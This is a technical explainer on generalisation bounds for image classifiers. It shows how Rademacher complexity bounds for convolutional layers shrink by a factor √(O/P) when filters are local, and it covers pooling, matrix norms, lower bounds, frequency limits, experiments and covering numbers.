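# Why local filters and patches tighten generalisation bounds for neural networks on images

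## What is a generalisation bound, and what do local filters restrict?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ship". Engineers usually build one by choosing a family of functions, such as neural networks, with adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm then sets the weights so that the function gives the right labels on a collection of example pictures. The goal is to label new pictures correctly, and a generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse the classifier can do on new pictures than it did on the examples.

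Convolutional networks process an image in small windows and apply the same weights in every window. On image tasks, they usually need fewer training examples than networks without these two restrictions, and the common explanation is that the restrictions suit images. Generalisation bounds make part of that explanation quantitative, because a more restricted family of functions generally has a smaller bound.

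### Training error, test error and the gap between them

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the basic set-up with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Suppose a training algorithm receives N labelled pictures, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The training error of a classifier is the fraction of those N pictures that it labels wrongly. Its test error is the probability that it mislabels a new picture from the same distribution, which people estimate in practice on pictures held back from training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. The guarantees below assume a single distribution, so they no longer apply if the new pictures come from a different camera.

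For a single classifier fixed before seeing the data, the gap between training error and true error is easy to control. The training error is like an opinion poll with N respondents, and it misses the true error by an amount on the order of 1/√N. But a training algorithm picks its classifier after seeing the data. A lookup table that stores every training picture with its label, for example, has zero training error and is useless on any other picture. The guarantee therefore has to hold simultaneously for every function the algorithm might have picked. This set of functions is called the hypothesis class, and for a neural network it consists of all the functions the network can compute as its weights vary.

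### How well can the class match random signs?

The price of covering the whole class depends on how flexible the class is, and Rademacher complexity is a way to measure this flexibility. The definition is in Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*. Take the training inputs x₁, …, x_N and flip a fair coin for each one, which gives signs σ₁, …, σ_N equal to +1 or −1. Find the function in the class F whose outputs agree best with these signs, and average the result over all coin flips:

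Rad(F) = average over σ of [ max over f in F of (1/N) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The signs are random, so a class that matches them well can match nearly anything. A class with one function has complexity 0, because that function's correlation with random signs averages to zero. A class of functions with outputs ±1 that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity 1.

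The standard bound then reads as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + 2 Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

Here Rad measures the complexity of the class of losses (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), averaged over possible training sets. The last term accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw. With N = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, it is only about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. The middle term, called the complexity term, is therefore the one of most interest.

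The proof first shows that the worst gap in the class is close to its average, then bounds that average. Replacing a single training picture changes the worst gap by at most 1/N, so by a standard inequality (McDiarmid's) the worst gap stays close to its average with high probability. This step produces the last term. To bound the average, the proof uses a second training set, a "ghost sample", of the same size and from the same distribution. The test error is the average error on the ghost sample, so the average worst gap is at most the average worst difference in error between the two samples. Swapping a picture with its ghost counterpart leaves the distribution unchanged, so each difference can be multiplied by a random sign without changing that average. Splitting the signed differences into two sums then gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity. *Lean Formalization of Generalization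 Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives a full version of this argument in the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step by machine.

If a class can label the training pictures in every possible way, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no error rate. For any random signs, such a class can produce a loss of 1 wherever the sign is plus and 0 wherever it is minus. The complexity of the losses is then about 1/2, twice that is 1, and the bound permits an error of 100%.

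### The calculation for linear predictors

Most norm-based bounds for networks grow out of one short calculation. A linear predictor multiplies each input entry by a weight and adds up, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩. Write ‖w‖ for the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and suppose that ‖w‖ ≤ B and that every training input has ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ R. Then, with E for the average over the coin flips:

1. Rad = (1/N) E max ⟨w, Σ σᵢxᵢ⟩ = (B/N) E ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖
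2. ≤ (B/N) √( E ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖² ) = (B/N) √( Σ ‖xᵢ‖² )
3. ≤ (B/N) √( N R² ) = BR/√N

In the first line, the best w points in the same direction as Σ σᵢxᵢ and has the maximum length B. The inequality in the second line holds because the average of a quantity is never more than the square root of its average square. Expanding the square gives terms σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. When i ≠ j, σᵢσⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so those terms average to zero and only the ‖xᵢ‖² remain. For the same reason, a random walk of N steps of length R typically ends about R√N from its start, far short of RN.

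The input dimension d appears nowhere in BR/√N. A predictor with a million weights has the same bound as one with a thousand, provided B and R are the same. (That proviso can hide something. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image of 1,024 pixels can have norm up to 32, and a larger image can have a larger norm, so dimension may return through R.)

The calculation has little slack. In *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) prove upper and lower bounds on the complexity of norm-limited linear classes, and for the Euclidean norm BR/√N is the correct worst-case rate. Learning can still take fewer examples than this rate suggests. In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) point out that Rademacher complexity grows with the range of a predictor's outputs, which may be irrelevant if the loss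 is capped at 1. For linear predictors in low dimension, a different measure of flexibility, which stops growing at d, gives a better estimate of the number of examples needed.

A linear predictor returns a score, whose sign gives the label. To get from scores to errors, Bandeira and colleagues replace the count of mistakes with a margin loss, which is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label with a score beyond some margin γ, and falls linearly in between. The slope of this loss is at most 1/γ, so it multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ (Talagrand's contraction lemma), and the complexity term becomes 2BR/(γ√N). With B = 10, R = γ = 1 and N = 50,000, this term is about 0.09, and with a quarter as many examples it is about 0.18.

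### Filters, patches and the running example

A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 1,024 pixels. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3. It covers a 3 by 3 block of the image, called a patch, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the nine products. The filter then moves to the next patch and does the same. The number of pixels it moves each time is the stride.

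With a stride of 1, and with edges that wrap around so that the last column counts as the neighbour of the first, the filter has 1,024 positions. This gives P = 1,024 patches with k = 9 entries each. Ordinary networks often pad the border with zeros instead, but wrapping around simplifies the mathematics by making all positions alike. The overlap O is the largest number of patches in which any one pixel appears. Every pixel lies in nine patches, so O = 9. If the patches tiled the image without overlapping, O would be 1.

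In the notation of Vardi and colleagues, the j-th patch is a function φⱼ that picks out k of the d input entries, and the layer returns the P numbers ⟨w, φⱼ(x)⟩, where w is the filter. A fixed non-linear function then acts on each number separately. This is usually the rectifier, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Most networks use many filters side by side so that different filters can respond to different features, such as vertical edges or corners, but a single filter is enough to show the structure.

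This layer restricts the network in two separate ways. Each output depends on only one small patch (locality), and every position uses the same nine weights (weight sharing). Together with the wrap-around edges, weight sharing makes the layer translation equivariant, which means that shifting the image three pixels to the right shifts the grid of outputs by the same amount and changes nothing else. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, note that ordinary convolutional networks have this property only approximately, because of edge effects.

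Pooling usually comes afterwards. Max pooling replaces a window of outputs with their maximum, and average pooling replaces it with their mean. If the window covers the entire grid, the pooled value does not change when the image shifts, which is what we want for a label like "cat".

Each filter is local only with respect to its own layer's input. A second 3 by 3 filter that works on the outputs of the first depends on a 5 by 5 block of the original image, and a deep stack can depend on all of it. A single layer followed by a sum over positions is more limited. It cannot determine whether two pixels ten columns apart have the same shade, since no patch contains both. If the labels depended on that, the network would have a high training error, and its test error would also be high even if the generalisation gap were small. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as the general trade-off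 in choosing a class, since a smaller class makes the gap easier to control but may exclude every good classifier.

### The same layer as a large matrix

A convolution is a linear operation, so one can write it as a matrix acting on the image, with the pixels strung out in a single column. Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a small example without wrap-around. A 2 by 2 filter has six positions on a 3 by 4 input, so the matrix has 6 rows and 12 columns. Its first row is

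w₁₁ w₁₂ 0 0 w₂₁ w₂₂ 0 0 0 0 0 0

and each of the other rows holds the same four weights in other places. Of the 72 entries, 48 are zero, and the remaining 24 take only four different values.

In the running example, the matrix is 1,024 by 1,024. Only 9,216 of its 1,048,576 entries can be nonzero, and these repeat the same nine numbers. Most of the theory compares this convolutional network with two architectures that loosen the restrictions one at a time. In a locally connected network (LCN), each output still depends on one patch but has its own nine weights. In a fully connected network (FCN), each output depends on every pixel. The counts below are for one layer with 1,024 hidden units and exclude the weights after it.

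| Network | Local? | Shared? | What the matrix may contain | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | no | no | any entries | 1,048,576 |
| LCN | yes | no | nine free entries per row, zeros elsewhere | 9,216 |
| CNN, one filter | yes | yes | the same nine numbers in each row, zeros elsewhere | 9 |

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) make the same three-way comparison for patches that do not overlap, with counts of P²k, Pk and k.

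The matrix form also shows that "the size of the weights" is ambiguous. The norm of the filter counts each of the nine weights once. The Frobenius norm of the matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since the filter appears in 1,024 rows, this norm is √1,024 = 32 times the filter norm. A third quantity, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

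Two 3 by 3 filters of norm 1 can give matrices with different spectral norms. If a filter has a single weight of 1 and eight zeros, it copies the image, perhaps shifted, and its matrix has spectral norm 1. If all nine weights equal 1/3, the filter turns a uniformly grey image into one three times as bright, and its matrix has spectral norm 3. Both matrices have Frobenius norm 32. For any 3 by 3 filter of norm 1, the spectral norm lies between 1 and 3.

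A Frobenius-norm bound for arbitrary matrices is therefore 32 times larger with the matrix norm than it would be with the filter norm. For this reason, Lin and Zhang argue for bounding the complexity by the filter norm. Removing the factor of 32 does not automatically give a tighter bound, though, because the rest of the network has a norm too. Average pooling over all positions gives each of the 1,024 outputs a weight of 1/1,024, so the weight vector has norm 1/32. Behboodi and Cesa observe that the two factors then cancel exactly. Any comparison between bounds for different architectures therefore has to track which norm it holds fixed. Below, M₂ limits the norm of the filters, with each shared filter counted once, and M₁ limits the norm of the output weights.

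### Why counting weights is not enough

Having nine weights instead of a million only partly explains why convolutional networks need fewer examples. Classical theory connects a network's flexibility to its number of weights, but the connection is loose because a network with few weights can be flexible and one with many can be inflexible.

A model with very few weights can still have unlimited flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α. If the sign of the curve gives the label, then for any number n, there are n points on the line that the family can label in every possible way by varying α. This means the family has infinite VC dimension.

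Networks with far more weights than training examples can generalise well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known evidence in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels. The results below are for training without data augmentation or weight decay, two common aids to generalisation.

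| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| FCN, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| FCN, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

All three networks fit the true training labels perfectly. The generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points for the convolutional network and 48 to 50 for the fully connected ones, although they had similar numbers of weights. The number of weights therefore does not explain the difference. Besides using local filters, the convolutional network (an Inception design) is deeper and uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Without batch normalisation, its test accuracy was still 82%.

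The last column is a bigger problem for the theory, because the convolutional network could fit random labels too, despite its locality and weight sharing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Rademacher complexity of such a class, with outputs of ±1, should be close to its maximum of 1. This complexity does not depend on the labels, so a bound for the whole class has to allow for the random-label run, in which the gap was about 90 points. It therefore cannot guarantee a gap as small as the 14 points in the other run.

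Limiting the norm of the weights can, in principle, avoid this problem. A network may be able to compute an enormous class of functions, but only a modest class with small weights. In the bound BR/√N, for example, only the size of the weights matters. The limit B must be fixed before the data arrive, but one can prove the bound for a list of limits at once, giving each an equal share of δ, and after training use the smallest limit that the trained weights satisfy. With a hundred limits, N = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, this raises the confidence term only from 0.7 to about 1 percentage point.

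There is also some reason to expect that training favours small norms. Zhang and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, converges to a solution with small norm for linear models, and Vardi and colleagues point to similar results for networks with rectifiers. These results are a reason to look at norms, but norm-based bounds for deep networks often track the measured gap poorly, so the results don't show that norms explain the gap.

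Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a limit on any bound of this type. If the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new pictures, a network that fits its training set perfectly has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error on new pictures. No valid bound on the gap can be lower than that, however many training examples there are.

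### An upper bound cannot show that a network needs more examples

All the bounds so far are upper bounds, so they also give upper bounds on sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. For the linear class, BR/√N drops below a target ε once N exceeds (BR/ε)². With BR = 10 and ε = 0.1, 10,000 examples are therefore enough, though perhaps 500 would be too.

This matters when comparing architectures. Suppose the best available bound on the gap is 0.1 for a CNN and 0.8 for an FCN. Both true gaps could be 0.05, and the bounds would then differ only because the mathematics for the FCN is cruder. Lahoti and colleagues make this objection to several earlier papers, which proved tighter upper bounds for CNNs but no matching lower bound for FCNs on the same task. Those results don't rule out that an FCN does just as well when the images have local structure.

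Proving that FCNs need more examples than CNNs requires a lower bound, meaning a number of examples below which the FCN fails. This is difficult because a wide enough FCN can imitate any CNN, as Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* In the running example, the FCN can do this by setting 1,039,360 of its weights to zero and the other 9,216 to copies of nine numbers. A training algorithm could impose this pattern, and the FCN would then need no more examples than the CNN. So no lower bound that holds for FCNs under every training algorithm can exceed what a CNN needs. To prove that FCNs need more, one has to restrict the algorithm, for instance to gradient descent from random initial weights.

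The two bounds must also concern the same task. Li and colleagues criticise an earlier attempt, by Du and colleagues in 2018, for comparing different tasks. Du and colleagues proved that few examples suffice to learn a convolutional filter and that many are necessary to learn linear classifiers in general.

Lower bounds on the complexity term are a different kind of result, despite the similar name. Behboodi and Cesa prove that for their one-layer convolutional class, the Rademacher complexity on some distribution of data is as large as their upper bound, up to a constant factor. Nobody can therefore improve the bound substantially without assuming more about the data or measuring the weights differently. The result doesn't show whether photographs resemble that worst distribution, or how many examples an FCN would need.

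## How much do local filters lower the bound for one convolutional layer?

For one convolutional layer followed by average pooling, switching from full-size filters to local ones multiplies the complexity term by √(O/P), where O is the overlap and P the number of patches. Behboodi and Cesa proved this result in a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In the running example of 3 by 3 filters on a 32 by 32 image, the factor is √(9/1,024), or about 0.094. The comparison holds the norms of the weights fixed, but a network with small filters may need larger weights to do the same job, so the actual reduction can be smaller.

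### The bound with full-size and with local filters

The network in question applies several filters w₁, w₂, … to every patch and passes each response through the rectifier, written s below. It then averages each filter's P responses into one number and combines these averages with output weights u₁, u₂, …:

f(x) = Σ_c u_c · (1/P) Σⱼ s(⟨w_c, φⱼ(x)⟩)

The limits M₁, M₂ and R are as before, except that M₂ now applies to all the filters taken together. (The largest image norm in the training set will do for R.)

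A full-size filter has as many weights as the image has pixels, here 32 by 32, and wraps around the edges as it moves. A layer of such filters still shares its weights and is still translation equivariant, but it is not local. For this class, Behboodi and Cesa prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2RM₁M₂/√N + 4√( 2 ln(4/δ) / N ).

This is for a loss that changes no faster than the score. For a margin loss with margin γ, one divides the middle term by γ. The number of filters, the number of colour channels and the number of pixels do not appear. With local filters the middle term becomes

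2 √(O/P) · RM₁M₂/√N

and the last term stays as it was. A 3 by 3 filter is just a full-size filter with 1,015 of its weights set to zero, so the first bound already covered local networks. The second one gives the size of the improvement.

### Where the factor comes from

The argument is easiest to follow with a single filter w and a single output weight, fixed at M₁. We use the notation from the calculation for linear predictors and take the maximum over all filters of norm at most M₂.

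1. Rad = (M₁/N) E max (1/P) Σⱼ Σᵢ σᵢ s(⟨w, φⱼ(xᵢ)⟩)
2. ≤ (M₁/N) (1/P) Σⱼ E max Σᵢ σᵢ s(⟨w, φⱼ(xᵢ)⟩)
3. ≤ (M₁/N) (1/P) Σⱼ E max ⟨w, Σᵢ σᵢ φⱼ(xᵢ)⟩
4. ≤ (M₁M₂/N) (1/P) Σⱼ √( Σᵢ ‖φⱼ(xᵢ)‖² )
5. ≤ (M₁M₂/N) √( (1/P) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖φⱼ(xᵢ)‖² )
6. ≤ (M₁M₂/N) √( N·O·R²/P ) = √(O/P) · RM₁M₂/√N

Line 1 measures how well a single filter can match the random signs on all patches at once. Line 2 moves the maximum inside the average, which can only increase the total because each patch position now has its own best filter. Line 3 removes the rectifier by the contraction lemma, which applies because the rectifier's slope is never more than 1. This leaves a linear predictor at each position whose input is a patch instead of an image, so line 4 repeats the calculation for linear predictors from the previous section. Line 5 holds because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

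The argument uses locality only in line 6. In the sum of the squared norms of an image's patches, each squared pixel value appears once for every patch that contains the pixel, so at most O times. The sum is therefore at most O‖x‖², which is at most O·R². In the running example, every pixel lies in exactly nine patches, so the sum is exactly 9‖x‖² and the root-mean-square norm of the 1,024 patches is 0.094‖x‖. With full-size filters, every "patch" is a shifted copy of the whole image, so O = P and the factor is 1.

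Several filters need one more step. The rectifier satisfies s(λz) = λs(z) for positive λ, so one can pull the norm of each filter out in front of its response. The squared norms add up to at most M₂², and the worst case is to spend all of it on one filter, which leads back to the calculation above. That is why extra filters do not increase the bound. (If the output weights can have either sign, the corresponding step in Vardi and colleagues costs a factor of √2, which does not appear in Behboodi and Cesa's bound. It would affect full-size and local filters alike.)

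The proof does not use weight sharing after line 2. By then each position has its own filter, so the remaining lines also hold for a locally connected network (LCN) if every filter has norm at most M₂. This condition is permissive, since 1,024 separate filters of norm M₂ have a combined norm of 32M₂. Under this condition, the bound is the same for an LCN as for a CNN, so the factor √(O/P) comes from locality alone.

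### What the factor amounts to in numbers

When every pixel lies in the same number of patches, the factor simplifies because O/P = k/d, the share of the image that one patch covers. This follows because the P patches have Pk entries in total and each of the d pixels appears O times, so Pk = Od. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on the stride. For example, 4 by 4 patches on a 32 by 32 image give 1/64 both when they tile the image (O = 1, P = 64) and when they move one pixel at a time (O = 16, P = 1,024).

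For an n by n filter in the running example, the factor is n/32. The table uses R = γ = 1, M₁M₂ = 10 and N = 50,000. Its last column gives the number of examples at which each layer's complexity term equals that of the full-size layer.

| Filter | Factor √(O/P) | Complexity term | Examples for a term of 0.089 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 1 | 0.089 | 50,000 |
| 11 by 11 | 0.344 | 0.031 | about 5,900 |
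| 5 by 5 | 0.156 | 0.014 | about 1,220 |
| 3 by 3 | 0.094 | 0.0084 | about 440 |
| 1 by 1 | 0.031 | 0.0028 | about 49 |

At equal norms, a layer of 3 by 3 filters needs about 1/114 as many examples as a layer of full-size filters to reach the same complexity term. The complete guarantee improves by less, because locality does not reduce the last term. In Behboodi and Cesa's version, that term is 0.062 at N = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, several times the complexity term for 3 by 3 filters. Even in the tighter version from the previous section, it grows from 0.007 to 0.07 when the number of examples falls from 50,000 to 440.

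The 1 by 1 filter in the last row of the table has the smallest bound, even though it can measure only the brightness of single pixels. The factor lowers the bound for small filters whether or not they are useful for the task.

The saving also grows with the image. For a 3 by 3 filter on a 224 by 224 pixel image, the factor √(k/d) is 3/224, or 0.013. But much of this saving only offsets the growth of R. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, R can be as large as √d, so R√(k/d) is at most √k, which is 3 for images of any size.

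### Without pooling, the overlap replaces the width

Vardi and colleagues earlier found a bound for convolutional layers in which the factor is √O, with no division by P. The two results are consistent because they hold different quantities fixed.

Their network has one filter and no pooling. Each of the P responses has its own output weight, and M₁ now limits the norm of all P of these weights. Instead of the filter norm, they limit the spectral norm of the layer's matrix. Call this limit S. For the rectifier, the Rademacher complexity is then at most

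√(2O) · RM₁S/√N.

Without the convolutional structure, no bound in terms of S can be this small. Vardi and colleagues prove that if only the matrix's spectral norm is constrained and the input dimension is high enough, a rectifier network with n hidden units can realise, with margin ε, every labelling of a set of points whose size is proportional to n(RM₁S/ε)². The number of examples needed to learn such networks in the worst case therefore grows with the width n, even when S is fixed.

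The construction relies on the rectifier. It starts with a set of perpendicular inputs and a choice of which ones should get a high score. The weights are set so that each hidden unit responds to each chosen input with +a or −a, at random, and to the other inputs with zero. All hidden units have the same output weight, M₁/√n. Without the rectifier, the positive and negative responses to a chosen input would nearly cancel in the sum. The rectifier sets the negative responses to zero and leaves about n/2 responses of size a, so the score is about M₁a√n/2. The random signs also keep the spectral norm low. In a smaller example from the same paper, an n by n matrix with random entries ±1/√n has a spectral norm that is, on average, below a constant that does not depend on n. Replacing the entries with their absolute values raises the spectral norm to √n, which is 32 for n = 1,024.

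A local layer limits this effect because its units see so little of the image. No row of a matrix can have a norm above the matrix's spectral norm, so every filter has norm at most S. The proof then follows the same lines as the one above, with a sum over patches instead of an average. In a fully connected layer each of the n units reads the whole image, and the squared norms of what they read add up to nR². In a local layer the total is at most O·R². In the running example, 9 takes the place of 1,024. (Here too the argument would work with different filters at different positions.)

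Average pooling gives all P responses the same output weight, and the norm of these weights is at most M₁/√P (1/32 of M₁ in the running example). Replacing M₁ with M₁/√P in the bound of Vardi and colleagues changes √O to √(O/P). The filter norm M₂ can also replace S, because the proof uses no other property of the matrix. The result is Behboodi and Cesa's bound for one filter, apart from the factor of √2.

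The 1/√P comes from pooling, which also benefits full-size filters. Going from full-size to local filters lowers the factor from √P to √O without pooling, and from 1 to √(O/P) with it. In both cases, the factor is multiplied by √(O/P).

Vardi and colleagues leave open whether a bound in terms of the spectral norm S needs the factor O at all, and there is some reason to doubt it. Take the filter whose nine weights are all 1/3, which has norm 1 and spectral norm 3, and apply it to a uniformly grey image of norm R. The vector of responses has norm 3R. This is √O times R in terms of the filter norm, so the factor is necessary there, but it is just S times R in terms of the spectral norm. Another theorem in the same paper avoids the factor O for activation functions much smoother than the rectifier. With average pooling, it gives a factor of S/√P, which for a 3 by 3 filter of norm 1 lies between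 1/32 and 3/32. However, its dependence on the product RS is worse, and becomes exponential for a smoothed version of the rectifier.

### Is the bound larger than it has to be?

Behboodi and Cesa's lower bound on the complexity, mentioned in the previous section, shows that for worst-case data the upper bound for full-size filters is not much looser than the one for local filters. If it were, the factor of 0.094 would mean little. The lower bound applies to full-size filters with the rectifier and average pooling.

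The proof uses filters whose weights are all equal. A full-size filter of norm M₂ then has 1,024 weights of M₂/32. On a uniformly bright image of norm R, each pixel has the value R/32, so the filter's response at every position is 1,024 × (M₂/32) × (R/32) = RM₂. Averaging these equal responses also gives RM₂, and the score is RM₁M₂. If all training images are uniformly bright with norm R, the network can give them all the score +RM₁M₂ or −RM₁M₂, matching the majority of the random signs. One sign typically outnumbers the other by about √N, so the complexity is about RM₁M₂/√N.

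Behboodi and Cesa state this step for all images without negative pixel values. This is too broad, because their calculation leaves out the factor of 32 in the norm of a constant filter. The theorem still holds, because it requires only one suitable distribution, and uniformly bright images provide one. But the restriction to such images matters to anyone applying the result to photographs. On images that are black except for a single bright pixel, the best pooled response is RM₂/32, and the complexity is 32 times lower than the bound.

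For the same uniformly bright images, a 3 by 3 filter with norm M₂ and equal weights gives a response of 9 × (M₂/3) × (R/32) = 3RM₂/32. The complexity is therefore about 0.094 · RM₁M₂/√N, so the local bound also can't be improved by more than a constant factor without further assumptions about the images. On this distribution, local filters reduce the complexity itself by as much as they reduce the upper bound.

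### Equal norms do not mean equal fit

In this example, the local network has a lower complexity because its scores are lower by the same factor. To separate the classes by the same margin as the full-size network, it would need output weights 10.7 times larger, which would cancel the reduction in complexity.

More generally, the highest score that a network can give to any image is RM₁M₂ with full-size filters and √(O/P) · RM₁M₂ with local filters. Locality shrinks the range of scores and the complexity term together, so it helps only to the extent that the local network can reach the required scores without a matching increase in its weights.

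Average pooling can make that increase very large. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter of norm 1 detects a pattern in one patch with a response of 1, and the other 1,023 responses are zero. Averaging divides the response by 1,024, so the output weight must be 1,024 to restore a score of 1. With R = 32 and γ = 1, the complexity term is 2 × (3/32) × 32 × 1,024/√N, or 6,144/√N, which stays above 1 until N reaches about 38 million. If the filter responded with 1 in every patch, as it might to a texture, an output weight of 1 would be enough and the term would be 6/√N. Max pooling would keep the single response unchanged, but the proof above relies on averaging.

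Whether locality helps on a given task depends on what full-size filters would need to produce the same scores. It helps in one of two artificial cases and not in the other.

In the first, the network has to give a score of 1 to any image that is black except for one pixel of brightness R. The best 3 by 3 filter of norm 1 has nine weights of 1/3. It responds with R/3 at nine positions, so its average response is 3R/1,024. The best full-size filter of norm 1 has 1,024 weights of 1/32. It responds with R/32 at every position, so its average response is R/32. The local network therefore needs an output weight of 1,024/(3R), and the full-size network needs 32/R. With these weights, both bounds have a complexity term of 64/√N. Local filters don't lower the bound here because the full-size filter responds to the pixel at every position and so needs a smaller output weight.

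In the second case, the image consists of 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and the filters move one block at a time. Every block contains the same pattern, with norm r, but each block is independently light on dark or dark on light with equal probability. A 4 by 4 filter of norm 1 that matches the pattern responds with r in about half of the blocks, and the rectifier sets the other responses to zero, so the average is about r/2. A full-size filter of norm 1 sums contributions from all 64 blocks, which mostly cancel because their signs are random. The sum has a root-mean-square size of at most r and is positive as often as negative, so its average after the rectifier is at most r/2. The full-size network therefore needs output weights at least as large as those of the local network. This lowers the bound for the local network by the full factor of √(1/64) = 1/8, so the local network needs 64 times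 fewer examples for the same complexity term.

When distant blocks of an image vary independently, making a filter large enough to span them doesn't help, but it still increases the bound. The comparison at equal norms overstates the benefit of locality when a large filter can usefully combine distant parts of the image.

### A small filter cannot be narrow in frequency

We can also restrict a filter by limiting its frequencies. Any filter on the 32 by 32 grid is a sum of 1,024 waves, which range from a constant through slow ripples to a fine checkerboard. A filter's frequencies are the waves that contribute to it. If the images vary only slowly, the filters need only the corresponding low frequencies. We might hope to make these filters small as well.

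Behboodi and Cesa point out that the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis restricts this combination, because a filter's number of nonzero weights times its number of nonzero frequencies is always at least P. A filter with q frequencies therefore has at least P/q nonzero weights. Each pixel then appears in at least P/q patches, so the factor √(O/P) cannot be lower than 1/√q. For example, if P = 1,024, a filter with 16 frequencies needs at least 64 nonzero weights, and the factor is at least 1/4. A filter with a single frequency covers the whole image, so locality does not lower the bound at all. This restricts how much locality can lower the bound for such filters, but it does not restrict how small the generalisation gap itself can be.

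The conflict is stronger for ordinary filters than the general principle implies. The principle requires a 3 by 3 filter to have at least 114 frequencies. But the Fourier transform of a compact 3 by 3 block is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in each direction. Such a polynomial can be zero at no more than 124 of the 1,024 points on the grid, so the filter must have at least 900 frequencies.

### What the experiments varied

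Behboodi and Cesa also trained networks and compared the generalisation gap with M₁M₂/√N, computed from the norms of the trained weights. They used rotated MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, each reduced to a two-class task, such as deciding whether a CIFAR-10 image belongs to the first five classes. They did not vary the patch size, so the experiments do not test the factor √(O/P).

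Behboodi and Cesa's theory covers "group convolutions", which use other transformations in place of shifts, and P is the number of transformations. Their experiments used up to 64 rotations and reflections, and the layers did not slide filters across the image. A fixed random layer first turned each image into 6,400 numbers, arranged so that rotating or reflecting the image only permuted them. The trained network then applied its filters to these numbers. Random rotations and reflections of the training images made the data symmetric.

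Across different sets of transformations and different numbers of examples, networks with a larger M₁M₂/√N tended to have a larger gap, and both quantities shrank as N grew. This is evidence that the norms are relevant to generalisation in a network with one hidden layer. Behboodi and Cesa first report that larger sets of transformations gave smaller gaps, but in their summary of the experiments they write that the gap seems lowest for medium-sized sets and that the trend is unclear. They also acknowledge that the bound is still far from the measured gap, and they conjecture that stochastic gradient descent tends to find networks in an even smaller class than the norm limits describe.

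The experiment that comes closest to testing locality varied the highest frequency allowed in the filters, using 3,200 training examples from CIFAR-10. Networks restricted to low frequencies had both a smaller generalisation gap and a smaller M₁M₂/√N. Behboodi and Cesa describe this restriction as locality in frequency, but by the uncertainty principle it tends to spread filters out in space rather than confine them to a small patch.

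The low-frequency networks also had lower test accuracy. Their gap was small partly because they fitted the training data poorly. On small training sets, allowing higher frequencies improved test accuracy up to a point but widened the gap. On larger sets, it improved test accuracy and slightly narrowed the gap.

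## What changes when the bound measures patches instead of whole images?

The proof for average pooling does not carry over to max pooling, because it splits the average over patches into one term per position, and a maximum can't be split this way. Max pooling also lets a single patch determine the score, so a bound has to allow for the largest patch as well as the typical one. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) gives an argument that covers max pooling. The resulting bound uses the norm of an image's largest patch, and the number of patches P appears only inside a logarithm.

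### Covering numbers

The argument replaces an infinite class of functions with a finite set of representatives. Each function produces a list of N outputs on the N training inputs. A cover at scale ε is a finite set of lists such that, for every function in the class, at least one list is within ε of the function's outputs on all N inputs. The covering number is the size of the smallest cover.

For example, take f(x) = wx, where the weight w and the inputs all lie between −1 and 1. Ten weights spaced 0.2 apart give a cover at scale 0.1. Covering D weights separately in this way takes about 10^D combinations, so the logarithm of the cover's size grows in proportion to D.

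A limit on the size of the weights allows a smaller cover, by a sampling argument that Ledent and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Suppose the D weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Draw t coordinates at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and replace each weight by the fraction of draws that hit it. The root-mean-square distance between the new weight vector and the old one is at most 1/√t, so at least one outcome of the draws is that close. There are at most D to the power t outcomes, and the logarithm of this bound is t × ln(D), which grows only logarithmically with the number of weights. For a distance of 0.1 we need t = 100, so with a million weights the logarithm is at most 100 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1,400.

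A cover gives a bound on Rademacher complexity because there is a limit to how well a finite set of lists can match random signs. If the cover contains M lists of N entries between −1 and 1, the correlation between the signs and the best-matching list is on average at most √(2 ln M / N) (Massart's lemma). The whole class can exceed this bound by at most ε.

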